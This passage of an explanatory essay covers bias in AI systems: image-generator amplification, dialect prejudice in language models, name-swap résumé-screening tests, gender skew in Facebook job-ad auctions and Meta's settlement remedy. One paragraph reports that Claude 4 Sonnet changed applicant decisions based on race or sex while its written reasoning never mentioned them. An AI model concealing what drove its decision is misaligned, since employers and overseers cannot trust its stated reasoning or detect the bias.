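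Critics can reply that a court has more than two options. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a court date is in practice a sign of poverty. If it is, the court could help defendants get to their hearings instead of scoring them, but an engineer whose job is to make the score fairer is unlikely to suggest that.

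## Do models copy the unevenness in their data or add to it?

According to the argument from data, a model should repeat the unevenness of the records it learns from. Some researchers think models exaggerate that unevenness, which they call bias amplification. Other tests have found models favouring the groups that employers have historically passed over. These findings conflict partly because some researchers compare a model's output with its training data and others compare it with the real world.

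### How researchers calculate amplification

The calculation is easiest to follow with pictures. Stable Diffusion is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. It learned from LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web, so outsiders can compare its training data with its output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations. For each one they estimated the percentage of women in the training pictures, $T$, and in the generated pictures, $G$, and calculated

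$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

The formula measures how much further the output is from an even split than the training data. If women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, the data are 25 percentage points from an even split and the output is 40, so the amplification is 15 points. A negative result would mean that the model had reduced the imbalance.

The researchers generated 500 pictures of each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, using another model, CLIP, to classify the faces as male or female. The average amplification was 12.57 points, excluding occupations in which the model reversed the imbalance in the training data.

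Much of the amplification came from how people write captions. They tend to mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job, whereas the prompts never mentioned it. In LAION, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned the person's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

Suppose the data contain pictures of 900 male mechanics and 100 female ones. If captions mention sex at those rates, 630 pictures of men and 32 of women are captioned only "mechanic". A model that perfectly copied the proportions in those pictures would draw women 4.8% of the time when prompted for a "mechanic". The formula would give an amplification of 5.2 points, because it compares 4.8% with the 10% of women in all the pictures.

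Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that don't mention sex | 4.35 |

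Wording prompts more like the training captions also helped bring their meanings closer. Many training pictures of a "president" showed the head of a company or a club, while the model mostly drew heads of state. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure slightly understates the problem, since more than half of the captions state the person's sex and the model nearly always matched it. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that don't state the person's sex.

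Some amplification remained unexplained, and the amount depended heavily on the prompt. In the strictest comparison in the table, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" a worker.

Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. But if the model is mostly copying a habit of caption writers, rewriting the captions would be a fairly easy fix. If captions for male mechanics mentioned sex as often as those for female mechanics, 10% of the images captioned only "mechanic" would again show women. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

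In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with US labour statistics. They generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations. The model drew 99% of software developers as white, compared with 56% in the American workforce, and drew every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. Cooks in the United States are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Bianchi and colleagues think the race the model draws follows the prestige of the job, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

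Their percentages for race are rough because they used CLIP, itself a component of Stable Diffusion, to assign each face to whichever of three groups (white, Black or Asian) it most resembled. They also chose occupations partly because the real workforce in them was unbalanced, so the results don't give an average for all jobs.

The example of engineers shows how the two papers can both be right. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reproduces US statistics in which women are 15.4% of a broad category of engineers. Women are 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's pictures, an amplification of 5.4 percentage points relative to that workforce. The amplification is 15 points relative to all the training pictures of engineers, and zero relative to those whose captions don't mention sex. The workforce comparison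 matters to a publisher who worries about misleading readers, but a developer looking for the cause needs the comparison with the training data.

### Data that already distort the world

A model can also faithfully copy data that are wrong about the world. The word-association test found that web text matched the share of women in each occupation quite closely, but text and pictures are much less accurate about age.

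*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in all the online sources, although US census figures since 2009 show no clear age difference between working men and women. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Each of those pictures is accurate, and the gap comes from which men and women become famous and how old they are when they are photographed.

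No census data gave both age and sex by occupation, so the researchers matched 867 kinds of job to industries for a fairer comparison with the census. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. Matching by industry is crude, since an industry includes both managers and cleaners, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the gap.

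Language models had learned the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the researchers measured how male and how old each of 3,495 social categories seemed, from "intern" to "chairman of the board". Categories that seemed more male also tended to seem older, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models gave similar results.

They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores. Each year of age helped men only 0.04 points more than women, or one point over 25 years, so the difference would matter mainly in a close ranking. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

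Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification. That is accurate relative to the census, because ChatGPT added an age gap where the workforce has almost none. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the résumés with the training data. The age gap in the résumés is smaller than the gaps among celebrities, so ChatGPT may even have reduced the gap it learned, although celebrities and invented job applicants are very different groups.

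The researchers also tested whether pictures affect people's beliefs, in an experiment with 459 Americans. Some searched Google for pictures of occupations, while a control group searched for pictures of things like apples and guitars. Everyone then guessed the average age of people in various jobs. The control group guessed 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as women's. Seeing pictures of occupations widened that gap by 0.84 years. If people later post what they have come to believe, some of the exaggeration may end up in the data for future models.

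### What preference training did to prejudice about dialect

Developers can change what a model has learned from its data, especially through preference training, but the change may be narrow. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared models' statements about African Americans with their judgments of people who write in African American English. The models included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*.

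Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of speakers with different dialects. Without mentioning race, they gave a model a tweet in African American English or in standard English, followed by words such as "A person who says this is", and measured how likely various adjectives were to come next. If "lazy" had a 2% probability after one dialect and 1% after the other, the model associated laziness more strongly with the first.

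When the researchers did mention race, the models' stereotypes of African Americans were fairly positive, but the stereotypes the models attached to the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists have recorded in experiments on people. They most closely matched American attitudes from before the civil rights movement.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), in reviewing this work, notes that the difference between open and hidden prejudice was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been through preference training. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human feedback reduced open racism and had no effect on prejudice about dialect. That would be enough to widen the difference without making the hidden prejudice worse. The people who judged the models' answers were probably looking for offensive statements about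 race, and they would seldom have seen a low opinion of someone's grammar as one.

Developers may also have made the problem worse before preference training. Their filters for low-quality text discard a disproportionate amount of African American English, according to research that *Dialect vs Demographics* cites. Text in the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score answers during preference training, were also about 4% less accurate on text in the dialect and often preferred standard English.

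*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Each model rated 2,019 tweets in African American English, and standard English versions written by paid workers, from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the difference between paired scores. Gaps on most other traits were smaller. Some of the gap in articulateness may come from the rewriting, since workers may also have tidied up hasty tweets.

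The gaps usually grew when the models received both versions at once, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This is worrying for hiring, where a model often has to compare candidates. The effect was weaker in other versions of Llama.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when tweets were shown side by side in pairs, but reduced it in Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when tweets were shown one at a time. They take the increase to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who had found that models respond more favorably when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race, not a dialect, and a model may have learned to speak well of Black people without learning to speak well of how some of them write.

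All three models date from 2024, so the retest is evidence that the prejudice remained after the preference training of that time. The strongest models of 2026 may show less of it or more.

### Why hiring tests disagree

Even the direction of the bias varies in tests that swap the names on job applications. Wilson and Caliskan examined three models that turn a document into a list of numbers, as a search engine might. They put names on 554 résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. White names did significantly better than Black names in 85% of their tests, and Black names did better in 9%. Men's names did better than women's in 52%, and women's did better in 11%. Résumés with White men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test.

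The choice of names strongly affected these results. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to one, so Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in web text. When they used White names as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 52% of the tests and White names in 22%.

The models seem to have responded to how familiar a name was as well as to the race it suggested. Black applicants would still lose out in practice, because their names are rarer in the text. But a White applicant with a rare name could lose out too, and collecting more text with rare names might help both. The comparison of equally common names is also imperfect, because it relies on names like Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older man.

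The models also didn't copy the makeup of each occupation. They preferred women's names for some engineering jobs, although few engineers are women. This is evidence against the prediction that a model trained on web text will favour whichever group already does the job. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models instead treat White and male as a general default.

Models that answer questions have given different results. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 choose between names from eight groups defined by race and sex. GPT-3.5 favoured White women in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. In the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 also favoured White names, but it favoured men over women by 1.9 percentage points. The two tests used the same version of GPT-3.5 or closely related ones, so the reversal on sex probably comes from the task.

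Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that a model's bias can depend on the rest of the prompt. They told models to screen job applicants and not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, the models treated candidates of different races and genders almost equally. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

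The preference changed little when the researchers removed phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added the 10% limit. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision because of the applicant's race or sex, its written reasoning never mentioned either one, so an employer who read it would not have seen the bias.

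Every prompt in that study included an instruction against discrimination, and the study had no comparison without it, so the models may have been overreacting to the instruction. The study also found that proxies can help the group that usually loses. Models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Removing the directions in the models' internal numbers that stood for race and sex reduced this preference, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

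*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with men's names, women's names and no names to see whether a name raised or lowered an applicant's score, which a test of only two names can't show. A Gemini model scored a weak résumé lower when it had a man's or a woman's name, while a Claude model scored a strong résumé higher with either. A DeepSeek model raised the score of the same strong résumé only when it had a woman's name. Adding any name changed some of the ratings, even where men and women scored the same.

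GPT-4o mini appears in four of these studies, so it is possible to keep the model roughly constant and change the task:

| Task for GPT-4o mini | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to interview an applicant | Gao and colleagues | Yes to Black names 0.6 points more often |
| Estimate a salary from a résumé | Keita and colleagues | $899 more for the male version |
| Write a résumé for a given name | Guilbeault and colleagues | Women 1.6 years younger than men |
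| Rate a tweet | Kondapally and colleagues | African American English less articulate |

These results don't show how commercial products behave. The software in the Workday lawsuit, for example, may combine a language model with other rules.

### How much depends on the developers

These results rule out the strongest version of the argument from data, that the data alone determine the outcome. Even when the résumés and names stay the same, the favoured group can change with the model, the task and a few lines of company description.

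The evidence better supports a weaker version, in which models repeat the unevenness of their data unless someone intervenes. By 2024 developers had worked hard to reduce open racism, and the models no longer showed much of it, but the prejudice about dialect remained. Similarly, after OpenAI added filters and other safeguards to its image generator DALL-E, Bianchi and colleagues found that it drew people in various occupations with a range of skin tones, but still drew household objects in a North American style when the prompt named no country. They attribute this to the fact that computer scientists had studied bias about occupations most, so OpenAI knew to look for it.

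The salary estimates are harder to explain this way. Gender bias is probably the bias developers know best, yet all five models Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher pay for men. The training may have covered whom to hire and neglected what to pay them, but this is a guess, since we don't know what the training contained.

Gao and colleagues think preference training explains why newer models stopped favouring White names. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference by 2026. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, as one would expect if the same kind of training caused both. Gao and colleagues don't regard a preference in either direction as fair.

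But they tested only one model from 2023, and newer models also learned from newer text. Model size may also matter, since Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names, 3 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had almost none. None of these hiring studies compared the same model before and after preference training. Meta has published both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could run that test. If the earlier version already favoured Black names, that would count against both the argument from data and the idea that developers overcorrected.

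Outsiders can't make these comparisons for most commercial models. Seshadri and colleagues could trace the amplification to captions only because LAION is public. They couldn't say how much of the rest came from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts, because CLIP's training data are secret. The three systems Wilson and Caliskan studied were built on a model from the French company Mistral, which hasn't released its data either. Wilson and Caliskan therefore had to estimate how common each name was from a different collection of text, which makes their explanation of the reversal less certain.

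If developers disclosed their training data, researchers could calculate $T$ in the amplification formula for more models. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of developers' choices, they would also need to know what the filters removed and which answers the judges preferred in preference training, and they would need a copy of the model from before that training. Even then they could easily draw the wrong conclusion, as happened with the 12.57-point figure, which came from entirely public data and was found to be misleading only when someone read the captions.

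## Do advertising auctions produce unequal outcomes?

Researchers can study how money affects paid adverts more directly than Noble could study how it affects search results, because anyone can buy an advert and the large platforms tell buyers the age and sex of the people who saw it. In experiments, they have found that a job advert can reach mostly men even when the employer asks the platform to show it to everyone.

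### How a platform chooses an advert

An advertiser gives the platform an advert, a description of the people who may see it, a budget and a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible. Whenever one of those people opens a page with room for an advert, the platform holds an instant auction among all the adverts aimed at that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to rank the adverts:

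$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is the platform's estimate of how good the advert's picture and text are. Usually the advertiser only sets a budget, and the platform's software decides how much of it to bid for each person. Machine learning therefore controls the bid, the action rate and the quality score, and the advertiser sees none of them.

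The platform shows the advert with the highest total, charges the advertiser and records how the person responded, which influences later predictions. It may also skip an advertiser whose advert the person has just seen, or hold back some of an advertiser's budget so that it lasts all day.

Advertising auctions can produce unequal outcomes even when the employer and the platform treat men and women the same. Suppose a job advert offers $1 a click, and the platform expects 1% of both young men and young women to click. The advert's bid is then worth $10 per thousand views for either group. Retailers want to reach the same people but will pay more for young women. Suppose the best rival bid per thousand views is equally likely to be anywhere between $4 and $14 for young men, and anywhere between $6 and $16 for young women. If the adverts' quality scores are equal, the job advert wins 60% of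 the auctions for young men and 40% of those for young women.

The employer could hardly tell from its bill why fewer women see the ad. If the winner of each auction pays the runner-up's bid, the employer pays an average of $7 per thousand views by men and $8 per thousand by women, because it loses the auctions for the most expensive views by women. It could close the gap by offering $1.60 a click, which would win every auction, but it would pay about 2.7 times as much for twice as many views.

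Now suppose that rivals offer $10 per thousand views for both men and women, but the platform predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click on the job advert. At $1 a click, the advert is worth $12 per thousand views by men and $8 per thousand views by women, so it wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. The platform expected women to click two-thirds as often as men, but no women see the advert, because each auction has only one winner. Even if the prediction is accurate, eight in every thousand women miss an advert they would have clicked on. In practice, rivals' offers vary, so the exclusion is seldom this complete.

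### A science-career advert in 191 countries

In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names associated with Black Americans were more likely to bring up adverts for a background-check service. She left open whether the service, Google or society was at fault.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, looked for the cause of a similar gap. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which ran the same Facebook advert in 191 countries. The website targeted men and women aged 18 and over and bid at most 20 cents a click. It later raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advert. Men saw the advert 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, a difference of 28%. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

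Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), so a lack of interest does not seem to explain the gap. Lower use of Facebook does not explain it either, since women made up 54% of its American users and tended to be more active than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the gap was wider in countries where women had less education or fewer jobs, and found no significant relation. That check was weak, because they counted the many countries without data as not above the median.

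The remaining explanation was that adverts cost more to show to women. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. For people aged 35 to 44, the difference was about 10 cents. One possible reason is that retailers could profit by bidding more for women. In data from one online retailer, women who clicked on its adverts were more likely to buy than men who did.

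The website paid almost exactly the same for a click by a man or a woman, about 12 cents. This doesn't rule out the price explanation, because the website had set the same maximum bid for everyone and may have lost the auctions for the women who were most expensive to reach. The women's higher click rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. If women cost more to reach, Facebook had a reason to show the advert only to those most likely to click, and they may not have been typical. Lambrecht and Tucker call the price explanation suggestive rather than conclusive.

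Similar adverts ran in the United States on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram, and men saw more of them than women did on all three. On Instagram, men viewed them 9,595 times and women 1,560 times. Instagram was the only platform where men clicked more often than women, so price and predicted clicks may both have reduced women's views there.

These results don't fit the economist Gary Becker's well-known argument that competition reduces discrimination. Becker reasoned that an unprejudiced employer gains an advantage by hiring people whom others undervalue, because they cost less. In the advertising auction, the women who miss out are more expensive to reach, so an unprejudiced advertiser doesn't gain that advantage. The results also don't fit the claim that companies neglect groups with little buying power, since women seem to have missed this advert because retailers valued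 them so highly.

### Changing the budget, the picture and the job

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test the effects of price and prediction separately. To test price, they ran the same advert to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it with the smallest budgets and under 45% with the largest. This supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation and suggests that small employers and charities are the most likely to fail to reach women.

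To test the effect of prediction, the researchers kept the budget and target audience the same and changed only the advert. An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. The image accounted for most of the difference. Adding text or a headline to an advert with a blank image had little effect.

The difference appeared as soon as the adverts started running, before many people could have responded. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women had not significantly changed how often they clicked. Facebook's software therefore seemed to be analysing the pictures itself. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the image. When the adverts could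 go to any adult in the United States, the audience was about 60% male for invisible pictures stereotypically of interest to men, and about 45% male for those stereotypically of interest to women.

Finally, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and the same target audience in North Carolina. Each job's advert had five versions, which showed a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman or nobody. The people who saw the adverts for lumber work were 90% male and 72% white. Those who saw the adverts for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw the adverts for taxi drivers were 75% Black. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers targeted Black voters in some parts of the state and white voters in others, then inferred race from the location of each view. About a tenth of the views came from elsewhere, and the researchers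 could not classify them.

All the job adverts competed for the same people at the same time, so competition from retailers cannot explain why one job reached mostly men and another mostly women. Changing the budget moved the share of men by about ten percentage points, while the share ranged from 15% to 90% depending on the job. On Facebook in 2019, predictions about content seem to have mattered more than price, at least for jobs with strong stereotypes. The experiment measured who saw the adverts, not who applied or got a job.

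A defender of the platform could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, so an employer loses little if fewer women see the advert. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed an audit to separate differences in delivery from differences in qualification. They ran adverts for different jobs at the same time to the same audience.

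Suppose two companies want drivers with the same licence and experience, but one company's drivers are mostly men and the other's mostly women. If a platform shows each company's advert mainly to the sex that already makes up most of its drivers, qualifications cannot explain the difference. In their 2025 paper, Imana and colleagues cite the 2021 audit as evidence that skewed delivery of job adverts may break anti-discrimination law.

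### Separating the platform from the wording

Changing the words of an advert can change its audience for two reasons. The platform's software may show the new version to different people, or the people who see it may respond differently. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, designed a field experiment on Meta to separate these effects. They ran three versions of an advert, each with about 33,600 views, and included a phrase aimed at women that they could hide from users but not from the software.

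| Version | What users saw | What the software could read | Women's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | General text | General text | 34.49% |
| Hidden phrase | The same general text | Phrase aimed at women | 36.56% |
| Visible phrase | "Women applicants encouraged" | Phrase aimed at women | 35.86% |

Women's share was 2.07 percentage points higher with the hidden phrase than in the control. The two versions looked identical to users, so this difference estimates the software's contribution. Making the phrase visible then lowered women's share by 0.68 points. Someone running an ordinary test would have compared only the control with the visible phrase, found a rise of 1.39 points and attributed all of it to the wording.

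Pal and Susarla say the software accounts for roughly three-quarters of the change, but their data are too noisy to establish that. The standard error of the 2.07-point estimate is 1.84 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 5.7. The other two differences were not statistically significant either. When Pal and Susarla repeated the experiment with lower bids, the hidden phrase appeared to reduce women's share, but those adverts had only about 1,600 views in total.

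The phrase was also an explicit hint about whom to reach, so the experiment tests whether Meta's software acts on such a hint, not whether it skews a neutral advert. Women received little more than a third of the views even in the control version, and the experiment does not explain why. The design is still useful, and a larger test with a neutral job advert could measure what the earlier studies had to infer.

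### Meta's settlement and the system it built

The US housing department charged Facebook in 2019 with enabling discrimination in housing adverts. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system was to blame. To settle other lawsuits, Facebook had agreed that year to stop advertisers from selecting people by age, sex or postcode for housing, job and credit adverts. This kept employers from deliberately excluding women, but it didn't change how Facebook delivered adverts that were already open to everyone.

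Rules against excluding men or women from a job advert's audience can also prevent advertisers from correcting an imbalance. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, so that they could spend enough on each for both to see the adverts equally often. Facebook rejected the adverts because it did not allow a job advert to exclude either sex.

In 2022 Meta reached a settlement with the US Justice Department and agreed to change the delivery of housing adverts itself. It built the Variance Reduction System, which it later extended voluntarily to job and credit adverts. For each advert, the system looks at everyone the advertiser is willing to reach and counts the adverts of every kind they have seen in the past 30 days. If women accounted for half of those views, their eligible share is 50%. The system compares this with the share of the new advert's views that women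 receive:

$$\text{variance}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{groups}}|\text{eligible share}-\text{delivered share}|$$

The job advert that retailers outbid had 6,000 views by men and 4,000 by women. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, its variance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 10%, so a tenth of the views would have to move from men to women to match that audience. While an advert is running, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advert's bids to reduce it. The part that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of each person and the latest variance, without receiving the person's sex or race. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from people's surnames and postcodes.

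The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that had to be close to balanced. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. An outside reviewer checks the results, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the figures.

### What the system costs

Imana and colleagues tested the system with adverts for a hair product, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services. They ran each advert once as an ordinary advert and once declared as housing, which turned the system on. They used 18 of the 36 pairs to measure variance by race, and in all 18 it fell from above 10% without the system to below 10% with it. Variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without the system.

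Meta does not publish the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of adverts that ran with the system on. This method assumes that the system works, so it makes the system look somewhat more successful than an independent baseline might. But the audiences did become much more alike, and the choice of baseline alone would not explain that.

With the system on, the adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests of the hair-product advert, both of the groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap between the groups narrows without either group seeing more adverts.

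In the worked example with different click rates, the job advert was worth $8 per thousand views by women and the rival's was worth $10, so showing the job advert to women costs someone an extra $2 per thousand views. Meta could cover that cost by accepting less money, but its system instead changes the advertiser's bids, so a fixed budget buys fewer views.

The system appears to do less for job and credit adverts, where its use is voluntary, than for housing adverts, where the settlement requires it. With the system off, the hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. That share was 55% to 60% when the advert was declared as a job or credit advert, and 43% to 44% when it was declared as housing. The test used only one product, with three repetitions for each category, so it cannot show how the system treats job adverts in general.

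The settlement's measure also has two loopholes. It counts views rather than people, so an advert that a hundred men each see once and one woman sees a hundred times has no variance by sex. It also gives large and small adverts equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet its target for race while leaving out the adverts that receive most of the views. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta does this, but the settlement would allow it.

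The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate advert for each group. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. An employer usually can't do the same, because it doesn't know the race of the people it wants to reach and the platform won't let it select them by sex. Meta could divide the budget for the employer.

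Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, adapted this method for an American state agency that advertised tax advice and grants to people starting businesses. The agency had no interest in profit and wanted to reach men and women equally, but it was buying views in a commercial auction, and Google had consistently shown its adverts to more users it labelled male. Splitting the budget between men and women would have left out people whose sex Google could not infer, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke therefore included those users in the split, which reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting only men and women.

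Meta's system was still running when Corpus and Koenecke published their paper in June 2026. They write that an advertiser can opt in by labelling an advert as housing, employment or credit, but that this raises costs considerably and gives the advertiser no real control over who sees the advert.

### The Dutch and French findings

The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job adverts from the website Indeed, with neutral pictures and wording. After about a week, Facebook had shown the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. According to KVIA, an American broadcaster, the group reported similar biases in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Women's rights organisations in the Netherlands and France used the results to file complaints.

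On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact in US law. The institute relied on Meta's failure to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, so it did not need to prove how the algorithm worked. It said that the company had to revise the algorithm. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the algorithm had mainly shown "typically female professions" to women.

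Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch organisation that complained, was interviewed in October 2026 for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. She said that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used people's sex, along with their age, location and interests, to decide which adverts to show. If so, the algorithm did not need a proxy for sex. The complaint also covered age, but the institute found no age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

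On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, similarly found that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently because of their sex. It gave the company three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Anadolu's account, published a year after the ruling, mentions no change to the algorithm and no further action by either country's watchdog.

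### Business model or past behaviour?

Both people's past behaviour and the platform's business model contribute to unequal outcomes. Past behaviour creates the differences that the auction acts on. Retailers bid more for women because women have been more likely to buy, and a platform learns from earlier clicks which people tend to respond to which adverts. The business model turns those differences into unequal audiences because the platform sells each view to the advertiser whose advert has the highest total value. If platforms showed job adverts at random among the people the employer wanted to reach, neither retailers' bids nor predicted clicks would affect who saw them.

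The experiments support this division. Ali and colleagues found two effects, both involving the auction. When they changed only the budget, the share of men in the audience changed, so price can matter even when the advert and the people who might see it stay the same. Adverts for different jobs also reached different people when the budget and the competition were held constant.

The role of past behaviour is partly inferred, because nobody outside Meta has seen the records behind its predictions. The transparent pictures showed that software was classifying the images, but not where it had learned to associate them with men or women. It most likely learned this from past clicks, since Facebook says it predicts how people will respond, but choices made by Facebook's engineers could also have contributed.

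A platform might defend unequal audiences by saying that its predictions are accurate and that users get what they want. This defence is more convincing for music than for jobs. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the best country and hip-hop albums, the audiences were 80% and 13% white respectively, and few people would call that unjust. But a click measures passing interest, which is a poor guide to who could do a job, and people cannot show interest in a job they never hear about. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test on Facebook, women who saw the advert were more likely to click on it than men who saw it.

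Women can miss job adverts without anyone at Meta or at a retailer intending it, and the experiments contain no evidence of such intent. But selling adverts by auction does not make this outcome unavoidable. Meta's own system brought housing adverts much closer to balance while the auctions continued, and splitting the budget did so more cheaply. Meta has had a working remedy since the settlement, so if its job adverts still reach very unequal audiences, that is largely because it has not applied the remedy to them as strictly.

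## When a system predicts cost or profit

Meta's auction can leave women with fewer job adverts because other advertisers will pay more to reach them. Much of the software that hospitals and lenders use also sorts people by what they will probably cost or how much they will agree to pay. The resulting disparities can earn a company money, lose it money, or go unnoticed because they affect nothing that it measures. A company that loses money from a bias has a reason to fix it once it finds out. It may need an outsider to point out a bias it has missed, but pointing out a bias won't be enough if the company profits from it.

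### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems run programmes that give very sick patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use a score to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such scores covered about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using a large academic hospital's records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

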